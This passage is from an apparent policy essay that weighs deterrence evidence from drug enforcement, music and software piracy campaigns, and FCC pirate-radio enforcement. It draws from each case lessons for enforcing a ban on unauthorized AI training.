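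Prices nevertheless fell overall during the period. Caulkins and Reuter (2010) estimate in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* that a dealer's risk of incarceration rose fivefold or more over 25 years, during which cocaine and heroin became substantially cheaper. This does not contradict Kuziemko and Levitt, since prices might have fallen further without the extra punishment. Smugglers may have become more efficient, for example, or found people willing to work for less.

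An increase of 5–15% is still much smaller than the simple model predicts. If prison risk accounts for $10 of a $30 price, a fivefold rise in that risk should raise the price to $70. Dealers may discount distant years in prison, underestimate p, or have so few other ways to earn money that they accept the risk for little extra pay. Each of these would also make a very long sentence for AI training less of a deterrent, though the last applies less to software engineers, who have better alternatives than most street dealers.

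In their 2014 literature review, *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter concluded that prohibition itself makes drugs much more expensive, but found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices further. The studies were few and had serious problems of measurement and method, so they could have missed a real effect. Miron (2003) also concluded that cocaine and heroin cost substantially more than they would in a legal market, though he thought earlier work had exaggerated the difference.

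A ban can raise costs without harsh penalties because illegal businesses cannot advertise, enforce contracts in court, borrow from banks or run large factories openly. A ban on training would similarly cut violators off from ordinary investors, cloud providers and insurers. If drugs are a guide, much of the deterrence may come from making the activity illegal and enforcing the rule moderately, and the harshest sentences may add much less. The comparison is weaker for a hobbyist who already owns the hardware and does not need to borrow money or rent space.

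### Why enforcement can raise total spending

In the table, buyers spend more in total as punishment gets harsher, even though they buy less. Economists call demand inelastic when a 1% price rise reduces purchases by less than 1%. Let P be the price, Q the quantity sold and ε the percentage change in Q when P rises by 1%, which is a negative number. Total spending is R = P × Q, and a small rise in price changes it by:

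dR/dP = Q × (1 + ε)

If ε is −0.5, the result is positive, so spending rises. If ε is −1.5, buyers cut back so much that it falls.

Almost four decades after his essay on crime, Becker took up the implications with Murphy and Grossman in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006). They showed that the less demand responds to price, the more it costs society to reduce consumption through enforcement. In a competitive market, buyers' spending goes to cover sellers' costs. When enforcement raises total spending, sellers are therefore using more resources on smuggling, hiding and bribes, or on compensating people who risk prison. The government also pays for police and prisons.

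An earlier version, *The Economic Theory of Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2004), concluded that when demand is inelastic, enforcing a ban is worthwhile only if the good makes society worse off on balance, counting the buyers' enjoyment. It is not enough for the good to be worth less to society than to its buyers. A tax on a legal good may also reduce consumption more than the best level of enforcement would, even if some producers go underground to avoid the tax.

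Whether demand for cocaine is inelastic is less clear. In the 2001 version of *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders*, Kuziemko and Levitt estimated that the price rose by 10–15% and, using earlier research on demand, that consumption fell by as much as 20%. If the price rose by 15% and consumption fell by 20%, total spending would fall by 8%.

Demand for unauthorized training is likely to be elastic among people who can buy a nearly equivalent legal AI service. It would be inelastic for a government or criminal group that wanted a capability legal providers refused to sell. In that second case, harsher enforcement could increase the money available for secret training. Supporters of a ban would probably accept that increase, but they could not use a tax instead, because a tax would let anyone willing to pay it go ahead with training.

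### Singapore and other strong cases for severity

Defenders of severe penalties often cite Singapore, where a trafficker can be hanged for carrying more than 15 grams of heroin. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, has said that the average weight of opium trafficked fell by 66% in the four years after 1990, when the death penalty began to apply to amounts above 1.2 kilograms (The Diplomat, 2024).

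Couriers may well have responded to the threat, but a lower average weight does not show that less opium arrived. A gang that once sent one courier with 3 kilograms could send three with 1 kilogram each, which would cut the average by two-thirds and leave the total unchanged. This is marginal deterrence, since the law punished larger loads more. A FLOP threshold that worked the same way might keep training runs small without reducing their number, which would help only if several small runs are less dangerous than one large run.

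The government's other evidence consists largely of opinion surveys. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Large Majority of People in the Region Agree That Singapore's Strict Laws* (2025) describes an online survey of 12,000 residents of six nearby cities. More than 84% said the death penalty deterred people from bringing substantial amounts of drugs into Singapore, and more than 82% thought it did so better than life imprisonment, according to Death Penalty News (2026). The respondents were members of the general public, and few are likely to have ever considered trafficking. The criminologist Mai Sato reviewed the ministry's studies and judged the evidence far weaker than officials claim. In notes for Academia.sg, she points out that an earlier regional survey did not use a random sample and included too many young people.

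Trends in drug use are also mixed. The Online Citizen's *Support for death penalty in drug cases rises, but youth arrests climb* (2026) reports that the minister cited a fall in drug arrests since the 1990s, while official figures show a 38% rise in new users under 20 in 2024. Arrests depend on police effort as well as drug use, so neither figure establishes how drug use has changed.

Singapore also backs its severe penalties with measures that raise p. Officers can demand a urine sample from anyone they reasonably suspect of taking drugs, and can search premises without a warrant. The law presumes that anyone with more than a set amount of a drug intends to traffic it. Former users may have to take regular tests for years after release, and citizens can face prosecution for drugs they took abroad. The country is a small island with only two road links to Malaysia. Iran executed hundreds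 of people a year for drug offenses in the mid-2010s, but it has a long border with Afghanistan and kept one of the world's highest rates of opiate use.

China's campaign against opium in the early 1950s is a stronger example of success. The Communist government largely eliminated mass opium use within a few years. It held public executions, but it also had informers in every neighborhood and held mass meetings where people denounced dealers. The Taliban banned opium poppies in Afghanistan in 2022, and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that the planted area fell by 95% the following year. Farmers feared punishment, but poppy fields are also visible from satellites for months before harvest, which makes them more like a large data center than a computer in a bedroom.

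### Cutting off an ingredient

A government can act against a chokepoint, a supplier on whom many small producers depend, instead of threatening the producers themselves. The effect depends on where in the supply chain it intervenes. Cocaine is cheap near its source, so traffickers can replace a lost shipment at little cost. Aziani (2026), writing about Peter Reuter's work, notes that even large increases in seizures near the source would have little effect on the countries where people use the drug.

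Illegal methamphetamine producers in the 1990s depended on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, ingredients of cold medicines. In May 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that supplied more than half of what the producers used nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next, mainly in California:

- The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%.
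- Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and admissions for treatment by 35%.
- Use among people under arrest fell by 55%.
- Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

This effect on price was far larger than the one Kuziemko and Levitt found from years of additional imprisonment, but the price returned to its old level within four months. Hospital admissions and other measures nearly returned to their old levels within about 18 months, as producers found new suppliers. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* compares the episode to Australia's heroin shortage in the early 2000s, when geography helped the police restrict supply much more than American police could.

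Later controls on the same ingredients had narrower effects. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) found that state restrictions on over-the-counter medicines reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but did not find that people used less of the drug. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that small laboratories became less common under laws that required a prescription, but prices did not change noticeably, probably because production moved elsewhere. The Bureau of Justice Assistance (2019) describes a shift to very large laboratories in Mexico. Producers can also change their recipes, and Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the wide choice of substitute ingredients among the reasons synthetic drugs are hard to police.

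Restrictions on the supply of AI chips should remain effective for longer than restrictions on methamphetamine ingredients did. Very few companies can make advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build, while methamphetamine producers needed only another source of a common medicine. But a graphics card can run for years, unlike ephedrine, which producers use up and must replace. Stopping sales would therefore slow the growth of illegal computing capacity but would not disable the cards people already own. The government would gain most by restricting supply before ownership became widespread.

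### One training run and a thousand sales

A dealer has to reveal his crime to strangers again and again. Police can pose as customers, offer an arrested buyer leniency for the dealer's name, or watch a street corner. Over a year of repeated sales, a risk of 1 in 4,500 per sale adds up to roughly one in five. Someone who trains a single model at home makes no sales, so even a year-long run might expose him less than a year of dealing would. For him to face the same risk as the dealer, the authorities would have to catch about one such run in five.

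Heavy drug users keep buying when prices rise because they are addicted, and when police imprison a dealer, his customers' money attracts a replacement. Training AI models is not physically addictive, so few hobbyists would feel a comparable need to break a training ban. Imprisoning one of them would also not draw in a replacement. A commercial market in forbidden models would create both problems, because customers would keep paying whoever could still supply them.

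The timing of enforcement may matter more than the length of prison sentences. Caulkins and Reuter argue that enforcement is better at preventing a mass drug market than at suppressing an existing one. When there are few sellers, each gets more police attention, and buyers struggle to find them. A ban on unauthorized AI training would also start with a small market if it took effect before many people had learned to train models at home and come to regard it as normal.

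## Software and music piracy

Copying music in the early 2000s took only a home computer and an internet connection, without the suppliers and customers that a drug dealer needs. Copyright owners could threaten enormous penalties but sue only a tiny share of the people who copied. Music piracy is therefore probably the closest large-scale trial of Becker's proposal, that severe penalties can make up for a low chance of being caught, involving equipment that nearly everyone owned.

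### The price of a shared song

Napster, released in 1999, let strangers copy music files from each other's computers. Successors such as Kazaa used peer-to-peer networks with no central server that a court could shut down. US copyright owners can claim statutory damages for each copied work without proving any financial loss. In 1999, Congress raised the minimum from $500 to $750 per work and the maximum for willful copying from $100,000 to $150,000. A House report from that year, quoted in *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset* (Eighth Circuit, 2012), said that many computer users thought nobody would catch them and did not take the existing penalties seriously. Congress therefore responded to a low probability of being caught (p) by raising the penalty (F).

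In September 2003, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) announced its first 261 lawsuits against individuals. Investigators found violators easily. They ran the same file-sharing software as other users, noted the internet addresses of computers offering songs, and used subpoenas to make internet providers name the customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2008), a digital rights group that opposed the campaign, counted 7,437 suits by the end of 2004 and 16,087 a year later. Most people settled for between $3,000 and $11,000. By the time the industry stopped suing individuals in 2008, it had sued about 35,000 people, and the average settlement was around $3,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Music industry stops suing song swappers*.

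Digital Trends' *Music, Movie and Software Piracy* estimates that 45.6 million people shared music during the campaign and that the chance of a lawsuit was about 1 in 8,129 a year. That chance is probably close to a lower limit. A Pew survey suggested that there were only 20 million file-sharers in early 2004. With that number and 35,000 suits over five years, the chance would be about 1 in 2,857 a year. The table shows the expected penalty for a year of file-sharing at both probabilities.

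| Loss if sued | p = 1 in 8,129 | p = 1 in 2,857 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3,500 (average settlement) | $0.43 | $1.23 |
| $222,000 (first jury verdict) | $27 | $78 |
| $3.6 million (legal maximum for 24 songs) | $443 | $1,260 |

At the average settlement, the expected penalty for a year of file-sharing was about the price of one song on Apple's iTunes store, 99 cents. The legal maximum would in theory have been enough to deter someone who copied a few hundred songs a year, but few defendants could have paid it. EFF describes a sugar mill worker in Minnesota who earned $21,000 a year and faced more than $500,000 in penalties because her teenage daughter had downloaded music. The RIAA offered to settle for $4,000, which she could not afford either.

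The statute's huge penalties mainly led people to settle, since hiring a lawyer usually cost more than the settlement and losing in court could be ruinous. Even so, the RIAA spent more on legal costs than it collected in settlements. Techdirt's *RIAA Spent $17.6 Million In Lawsuits… To Get $391,000 In Settlements?* (2010) gives figures from the association's accounts totaling more than $64 million in spending between 2006 and 2008, against about $1.4 million in settlements. That income looks too low for thousands of settlements at $3,500 each, so most of the money may have gone directly to the record companies, or many people may never have paid.

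### Three juries and $222,000

Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota was the first file-sharer to take her case to a jury. In 2005, investigators found more than 1,700 music files in a Kazaa folder under a username she regularly used. The record companies sued her over 24 of the songs after settlement talks failed. The jury heard that she had replaced her computer's hard drive after learning of the investigation.

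| Date | Decision | Per song | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2007 | First jury | $9,250 | $222,000 |
| June 2009 | Second jury | $80,000 | $1,920,000 |
| January 2010 | Trial judge's reduction | $2,250 | $54,000 |
| November 2010 | Third jury | $62,500 | $1,500,000 |
| July 2011 | Trial judge's reduction | $2,250 | $54,000 |
| September 2012 | Appeals court | $9,250 | $222,000 |

The trial judge ordered the second trial because he thought he had wrongly told the first jury that offering a song for download broke the law even if nobody downloaded it. He then called the second jury's award "shocking" and reduced it, but the companies rejected the lower sum and chose to have another trial. After the third trial, he ruled that the Constitution's guarantee of due process allowed at most three times the statutory minimum, or $2,250 a song.

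The appeals court disagreed. It applied a Supreme Court test from 1919, under which statutory damages are unconstitutional only if they are "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The judges refused to compare the award with the actual harm, because statutory damages exist for cases where harm is hard to prove. They also cited the "numberless opportunities" for copying music as a reason to uphold the award, which comes close to accepting Becker's logic. The companies had asked for only $222,000, for tactical reasons, so the court did not have to decide whether a multimillion-dollar award against an individual would be constitutional. EFF estimated that even the smaller award was well over 4,000 times the actual damages. In December 2012, Camara and Nesson's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2012) asked the Supreme Court whether the Constitution limits such damages.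 The Court declined to hear the case.

Unlike the juries in Andreoni's model, these juries did not hesitate. All three could have awarded as little as $18,000, and two of them awarded more than a million dollars. But they were deciding a civil case with strong evidence, and nobody faced prison. The system's weakness was that it was slow. It took seven years to get a final award against one person, who said she could not pay it.

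### What file-sharers did next

File-sharing fell at first after the RIAA announced in the summer of 2003 that it would sue individuals. Within days, weekly users of the file-sharing programs Morpheus and iMesh fell by 15% and 16%, as InternetNews reported in *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat*. In Pew's telephone surveys, the share of American internet users who admitted downloading music dropped from 29% in March 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, though some people may have just become less willing to admit it.

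Tracking people's computers avoids that problem. Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, followed more than 2,000 file-sharers through the first months of the campaign. Heavy sharers cut back much more than light ones, but a lot of music remained available. Later research found that sharing fell when the industry first threatened to sue and rose again after it said it would pursue only major offenders. Under Lemos and Stein's theory of strategic enforcement, light sharers should also have cut back to avoid becoming the next targets. But they had little to fear, because the industry never came close to suing all the heavy sharers.

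The early drop did not last. Traffic on peer-to-peer networks doubled between September 2003 and June 2005, according to the tracking company BigChampagne, and in 2007 an average of 9.35 million people were using them at any moment. The RIAA argued that the suits had kept the number of illegal file-sharers in check while legal sales grew. That is possible, since home internet connections were getting faster and file-sharing might have grown more without the suits. Fred von Lohmann, an EFF lawyer, answered in Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File-Sharing Litigation* (2008) that there was too little evidence to call the suits a strong deterrent. He accepted that they had deterred some people, but thought some of those had switched to less public methods, such as copying among friends.

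The recording industry could have concentrated its lawsuits. *Targeted Copyright Enforcement*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, applies this idea of Kleiman and Kilmer's to copyright. For example, the RIAA could have announced that it would sue the customers of one internet provider at a time. This approach requires being able to see who is sharing files, which the RIAA's investigators could already do.

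### Sweden makes file-sharers identifiable

On April 1, 2009, a Swedish law took effect that let copyright owners ask a court to order an internet provider to name the customer behind an IP address. The law mainly raised the probability of punishment, p, rather than the penalty, F. Internet traffic in Sweden fell by 40% overnight.

*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which did not change their laws then. Over the first six months, Sweden's new law reduced internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36%. File-sharing itself must have fallen by more than 16%, because part of the traffic came from other uses. If file-sharing made up half of the traffic, for example, it fell by about a third.

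After six months, the effects had almost disappeared. An earlier version of the study, Adermon and Liang's *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), describes how little enforcement there had been. Five audiobook publishers asked for a name on the day the law took effect, and film and music companies followed later in the year. All these cases were appealed, and by October 2010 none had produced a name. Several providers had also promised to destroy the records that linked customers to addresses. The first drop in file-sharing therefore came from the expectation of punishment, which appears to have faded when none followed. The trial of the operators of The Pirate Bay, a large file-sharing site, took place around the same time and may have added to the initial fear.

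Only digital music sales stayed higher. Spotify, the Swedish streaming service, had started a few months before the law, so some people who stopped file-sharing out of fear may have found a legal service they liked better. As TorrentFreak reports in *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014), Adermon and Liang thought lasting deterrence might require convictions.

### France sends warnings

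France relied on warnings instead of lawsuits. Under a 2009 law known as HADOPI after the agency that ran the scheme, a person caught sharing files first received an email, then a registered letter. After a third detection, the agency could refer the case to a prosecutor. Failing to prevent illegal use of one's internet connection carried a fine of up to €1,500, and at first courts could also suspend internet access.

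Economists disagree about whether this worked. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2012) compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries. It estimated that the law raised French sales of songs by 22.5% and albums by 25%. Sales rose by 30% in genres that people often pirated, such as rap, but by only 7% in genres they rarely pirated, as one would expect if piracy had fallen. The record companies supplied the data, and their international trade association paid Danaher to present the results.

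The increase began in the spring of 2009, when the law was in the news but not yet in force, more than a year before the agency sent its first warning. Publicity may have scared people early, as in Sweden. But anything else that made iTunes more popular in France that spring, particularly among fans of heavily pirated music, would have produced the same pattern in the data.

Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, surveyed 2,000 French internet users in May 2012 and found no substantial deterrent effect. On average, respondents put the chance of detection at 36%. A 10-point increase in that estimate was associated with a drop of only one point in the chance of using peer-to-peer networks. After correcting for the influence of respondents' own experience on their estimates, the study found no significant effect.

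Arnold and colleagues explain this with a model in which the first warning carries no penalty. People can start sharing files and stop when the first warning arrives, so p does not affect the decision to start. A higher p should still make people share less in order to delay that warning, but the survey found no clear sign of this either. People with many friends who pirated were more likely to use direct downloads and other channels that the agency did not monitor. Arnold and colleagues suggest that information about legal services, rather than fear, raised the iTunes sales that Danaher and colleagues measured.

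Very few people were punished under the system run by Hadopi, the French anti-piracy agency. In its early years, the agency sent a million first warnings, which led to 18 referrals to prosecutors and a single fine of €150, according to Unifab's *Le rapport d'activité de l'Hadopi en quelques chiffres* (2016). Over its first decade, it sent 12.7 million warnings and cost taxpayers €82 million, while courts imposed €87,000 in fines, according to TorrentFreak's *French Anti-Piracy Agency Generated €87,000 in Fines From €82m in Public Funding* (2020). Those fines average about one cent for each of the 8.3 million people who used illegal peer-to-peer networks in 2009. A government review proposed cutting the maximum fine to €60 while keeping the warnings, according to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

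The agency's successor, Arcom, judges the scheme a success. Arcom reports in *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025) that 75% of people who receive a warning are not caught again and that the number of peer-to-peer users fell to 1.3 million by 2025. But only 18% of people who pirate now use peer-to-peer networks, down from 73% in 2009. Most use illegal streaming or direct downloads, which the warnings do not cover, so some of those who were not caught again had probably switched methods. A ban on AI training that monitored only clusters above a certain size could likewise push violators toward smaller clusters.

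### Employees who report their employers

Software companies turned to informants instead. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members have included Microsoft and Adobe, pursues companies that install more copies of a program than they have paid for. It advertises for tips, which often come from current or former employees. In 2007, it raised its top reward in the United States from $200,000 to $1 million. Actual rewards depend on what the BSA collects and are usually far smaller, often a few thousand dollars.

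After a tip, the BSA's lawyers typically ask the company to audit its own computers and compare the results with its receipts. The company then buys the missing licenses and pays a settlement, often a multiple of their retail price. It has a reason to cooperate because it risks the same statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that small businesses had paid almost 90% of the $13 million that the BSA collected in North America the year before.

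If each employee who knows about the copying has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a company with 20 such employees faces an 18% chance of at least one report, and a company with 200 faces an 87% chance. Someone copying software alone at home has almost no chance of being reported. Companies also have money to pay a settlement, so both p and F are much higher for them. The chance that someone reports an unauthorized AI training run similarly depends on how many people the run needs.

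According to the BSA's own surveys, the share of software in the United States that was unlicensed fell from 22% in 2003 to 15% in 2017. The worldwide share rose from 36% in 2003 to 43% in 2009, partly because computer sales grew fastest in countries where piracy was common, then fell to 37% in 2017. These estimates do not isolate the effect of informants. They cover home computers as well as businesses, and software companies increasingly sold subscriptions that their programs verify over the internet, which made copying harder without any lawsuit.

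The figures are also sensitive to small errors. Researchers working for the BSA estimated how many programs people had installed and subtracted the number that companies had sold. Suppose they estimated that a country's 100 million computers had eight programs each, and companies had sold 640 million copies. The estimated piracy rate would be 20%. If the true average was 7.5 programs, the true rate would be only about 15%. An error of half a program per computer would therefore change the rate by nearly as much as the whole American decline.

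### Websites and internet providers

By the end of 2008, the RIAA had stopped filing new suits and turned to internet providers instead. Several agreed to forward its warnings and to cut off customers who ignored them. The association sent more notices in a few months than it had in the five years of the lawsuit campaign.

Governments can also order internet providers to block pirate websites. In France, providers have blocked more than 13,000 web addresses since 2022. Arcom reports that the audience of illegal sites fell 35%, from 11.7 million people in 2021 to 7.6 million in 2025. In a survey of people who watched illegal sports streams in 2024, 32% had run into a blocked site. Of those, 37% said they stopped watching illegally and 15% said they turned to a legal service.

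Blocking has limits too. Pirate sites reappear at new addresses almost immediately, and before 2022 French copyright owners had to go back to court for each one. Arcom says 66% of people who pirate use tools that can get around blocks, such as virtual private networks, which make users appear to be in another country. About 11% of French internet users watch illegal internet television services, and two-thirds of them started within the past three years. Part of the 35% fall may therefore reflect a switch to a different kind of piracy.

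British evidence suggests that the effect of blocking pirate sites depends on how many are blocked. Danaher, Smith and others found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services, because people moved to other pirate sites. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014 did increase the use of legal services. A chokepoint works poorly if violators can easily find another supplier, as methamphetamine producers did.

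Record companies also tried to make internet providers pay for their customers' piracy. They sent Cox Communications, a large American provider, more than 163,000 infringement notices, and argued that it kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while disconnecting people who did not pay their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion in statutory damages, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). An appeals court upheld part of the verdict but ordered a new calculation of damages.

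On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. As Jones Day explains in *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026), a provider is now liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. It must have encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it, and knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have left room for other forms of liability, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

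The ruling concerns copyright, and Congress could set a different rule for AI. But like an internet provider, a company that rents out computer chips serves mostly customers with lawful purposes. To get landlords and chip rental companies to help enforce a training ban, Congress would probably have to give them specific duties, such as checking who their customers are or reporting large clusters.

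### Cheap legal music

In 2008, the record industry's international association estimated that 95% of music downloads were illegal. Since then, services such as Spotify have offered most recorded music for a monthly fee, or free with advertisements. These services reduce the gain from piracy, and in Becker's model a smaller gain can deter people as effectively as a higher penalty. Suppose the probability of punishment, p, is 1 in 2,857 a year. To deter someone who would otherwise spend $1,700 on songs in a year, the penalty, F, must be about $4.9 million. If a $120 subscription provides the same music, F only needs to be about $343,000. That is still far more than the average settlement, so fear of lawsuits can explain little of the shift to streaming. Convenience probably matters more, since a subscriber doesn't have to search for files or worry about viruses.

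Studies of changes in legal supply support this explanation. When NBC removed its programs from iTunes in December 2007, Danaher and others found that piracy of those programs rose by about 11% relative to other networks' programs. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that Spotify reduced music piracy but also replaced some paid downloads. Good legal services do not eliminate piracy, however. In 2025, one in four French internet users reported consuming culture or sport illegally, even though Arcom lists 512 legal services.

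A training ban could use the same approach for people who do not want a dangerous model. If the FLOP limit eventually covered ordinary work by students and hobbyists, governments could offer them cheap time in data centers where inspectors check what they train. Fewer people would then have a reason to break the rule at home, but the offer would not attract anyone who wanted to train something the inspectors would refuse.

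## Unlicensed radio and forbidden listening

The record companies' investigators could easily find people who offered songs to strangers, but people who only downloaded them were much harder to find. The difference is sharper in radio, because a station has to send out a signal that anyone nearby with a receiver can pick up, including a government agent, while a listener sends out almost nothing. Governments have banned both unlicensed transmitting and listening to certain broadcasts, and the equipment for both was cheap and common.

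### Finding a transmitter

Agents locate an illegal station by direction finding. Some antennas pick up a signal strongly from certain directions and barely at all from others, so an agent can turn one to learn which way the transmitter lies. A second reading from another place gives a second line on the map, and the transmitter is where the lines cross. If the two places are a distance b apart, and the lines make angles α and β with the line joining them, the distance from the first place to the transmitter is:

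d = b × sin β / sin(α + β)

If agents take readings 2 kilometers apart and measure angles of 60° and 70°, the transmitter is about 2.5 kilometers away. An error of 2° would put the estimate off by about 86 meters, a distance that in a city could take in dozens of buildings. The agents therefore drive closer and repeat the measurement. At 100 meters, the same 2° error puts the estimate off by only 3.5 meters.

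In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio stations and tracks down unlicensed ones. In September 2025, its agents traced a signal on 89.3 MHz to a property in Manhattan, according to the New York State Broadcasters Association's *FCC Continues NY Illegal Pirate Radio Enforcement*. Bigger stations are easier to find because their signals reach more agents as well as more listeners. Unlike secret AI training, unlicensed broadcasting also has victims who notice it while it is happening, since licensed stations complain about interference.

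Finding the transmitter does not always lead to the person running it. Donovan (2018), in *Statement of David L. Donovan in Support of the PIRATE Act*, told Congress that a New York transmitter may get its programs by microwave from another state or by satellite from another country. In 2013, agents in Queens followed a cable from a rooftop antenna to a basement transmitter and a desktop computer supplying the programs. The building's owner later reported that the station was gone, but the government was still pursuing its operator in court in November 2017, according to DIYmedia's *FCC on Pirate Radio* (2018).

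Because p is the probability of being both discovered and punished, it is the product of the probabilities of several steps. Suppose agents locate 90% of stations, identify the operator for half of those, and fine a fifth of the operators they identify, and the government collects a tenth of the fines. Then p is only 0.9%, even though agents find 90% of stations.

### Larger fines for pirate stations

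Donovan headed the New York broadcasters' association, which wanted tougher enforcement. He said that the chance of getting caught was minimal and that most pirates who were caught received only a written warning. Fines for unlicensed operators were generally limited to $10,000 per violation and $75,000 in total, and stations that sold advertising treated them as a business cost.

Part of his argument for larger fines matched Becker's. Under the old limit, the FCC had to send out its monitoring truck several times to build up a significant fine. With a limit of $100,000 per violation, it would not need those repeated trips. He also hoped that larger fines would give federal prosecutors more reason to take pirate cases. If they did, a higher F would also raise p.

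Congress passed the *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act* (PIRATE Act) in January 2020. It allows fines of up to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total, before adjustment for inflation. It also tries to raise p by requiring the FCC to sweep the five radio markets with the most pirates every year, check them again within six months, and normally skip the initial warning letter. But the Act did not let the FCC go to court on its own for a seizure order or seize equipment it finds in use, both powers Donovan had asked for.

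The FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the year to September 2025. Inflation had raised the maximum fines to $122,661 a day and $2,453,218 in total, where they remain because the government froze FCC penalties for 2026 (Coats, 2026, in *White House Freezes FCC Penalties at 2025 Levels*). The agency issued six forfeiture orders (final decisions to impose a fine) and proposed ten more fines. It also sent 28 notices to property owners. It had hired six people under the Act, none of them that year.

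The six orders totaled about $3.55 million, but two-thirds of that was a single fine of $2,391,097 against Fabrice Polynice, who ran Radio Touche Douce in North Miami. Three of the six were for $40,000 each. The typical proposed fine was $60,000, one-fortieth of the maximum.

The government seems to have moved toward fewer cases and larger fines, the approach recommended in Becker's theory. DIYmedia, a website that tracks enforcement, logged 201 FCC actions against unlicensed stations in 2016, but only $65,000 in fines imposed. The FCC's database listed 185 actions for the period since 2020, according to Radio World's *FCC Updates Congress on Pirate Enforcement* (2026). Radio World's *Pirate Letters Were Sent to 41 Properties Last Year* (2025) reports that the agency imposed about $5.5 million in fines between January 2021 and December 2024. The two counts of actions may not include the same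 kinds of action, and the pandemic delayed work in the field.

### What operators actually pay

Three operators settled with the FCC in the year the report covers. Each agreed to stop broadcasting, to follow a compliance plan for 20 years, and to pay a much larger sum if he broke the agreement.

| Operator | Pays now | Pays only if he breaks the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jean Marius, Massachusetts | $10,000 | $587,775 |
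| Wilfrid Salomon, Florida | $10,000 | $347,665 |
| Brigido Danerys Gonzalez, Pennsylvania | $6,000 | $34,000 |

Together they owed $26,000, or 2.6% of the total. The suspended part could still deter them. The FCC knows who they are and can easily check on them, and each knows exactly what he could lose, like the Italian prisoners who were released early but had to serve their canceled time if they reoffended. The suspended part will deter them less if they could never pay it.

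Outside such settlements, the FCC has published no record of fines collected. In 2023 it fined two operators in Queens, Cesar and Luis Angel Ayora, $2.3 million. A spokesperson later told Radio World that the agency does not disclose whether anyone has paid. Luis Angel Ayora had never paid an earlier fine of $20,000, and the two resumed broadcasting after federal marshals seized their equipment in 2016. Scott Flick, a communications lawyer, assumed that most defendants could not pay even much smaller fines. He thought being sued by the Justice Department would still be painful enough to deter most people, but only if the department actually brought such suits.

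The New York State Broadcasters Association counted 35 FCC cases involving New York pirates in 2022 and 2023, four of which led to significant fines. If 100 stations were on the air, each had roughly a 2% chance of such a fine per year.

| What a fined operator ends up paying | Expected penalty per year |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 |
| $10,000, as in two of the settlements | $200 |
| $60,000, the typical proposed fine | $1,200 |
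| $2,453,218, the legal maximum | about $49,000 |

A station that made $3,000 a month from advertising would be worth running in every case but the last.

### The Supreme Court and unpaid fines

AT&T and Verizon paid large FCC fines for mishandling customers' location data, then argued that the agency had violated their constitutional right to a jury. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC because its orders do not oblige anyone to pay, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case again before a jury. In the meantime, no interest accrues on an unpaid fine, and the FCC cannot hold it against the person fined in its other proceedings.

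The decision did not change the law, but it made the law more widely known. The Congressional Research Service expects some companies to be more willing to refuse payment and wait for a trial. Pirate operators have less reason to pay than phone companies do, because they have no reputation or long relationship with the FCC to protect. Lawyers also told Radio World that federal prosecutors put drugs and violent crime ahead of unlicensed broadcasting. Polynice, who had been on the air since at least 2012, had also argued that his fine violated his right to a jury. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* notes that the decision undercuts his argument, but the decision also means he owes nothing until the government wins in court.

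The FCC still fines pirate radio operators, and in October 2026 it affirmed three fines of $20,000 (McLane, 2026, *FCC Declines Leniency for Massachusetts Radio Pirate*). Jacobson (2026), in *FCC Affirms Fines For Pirate Radio Operations*, asked what would happen if the operators ignored them.

A ban on AI training that gave its regulator the same powers would have the same weakness. A legislature could set a $50 million fine, but a hobbyist would face it only if prosecutors thought the case was worth a trial.

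### Buildings cannot move

Donovan considered landlord liability perhaps the most important part of the PIRATE Act. Operators move when agents find them, but as he put it, "you cannot move a building". Before the act, the FCC had to show that an owner was closely involved in the station, such as by supplying its electricity and internet connection. Now anyone who knowingly allows pirate broadcasting can face the same maximum fine as the operator. The agency first sends the owner a notice, which makes it hard for the owner to claim ignorance later.

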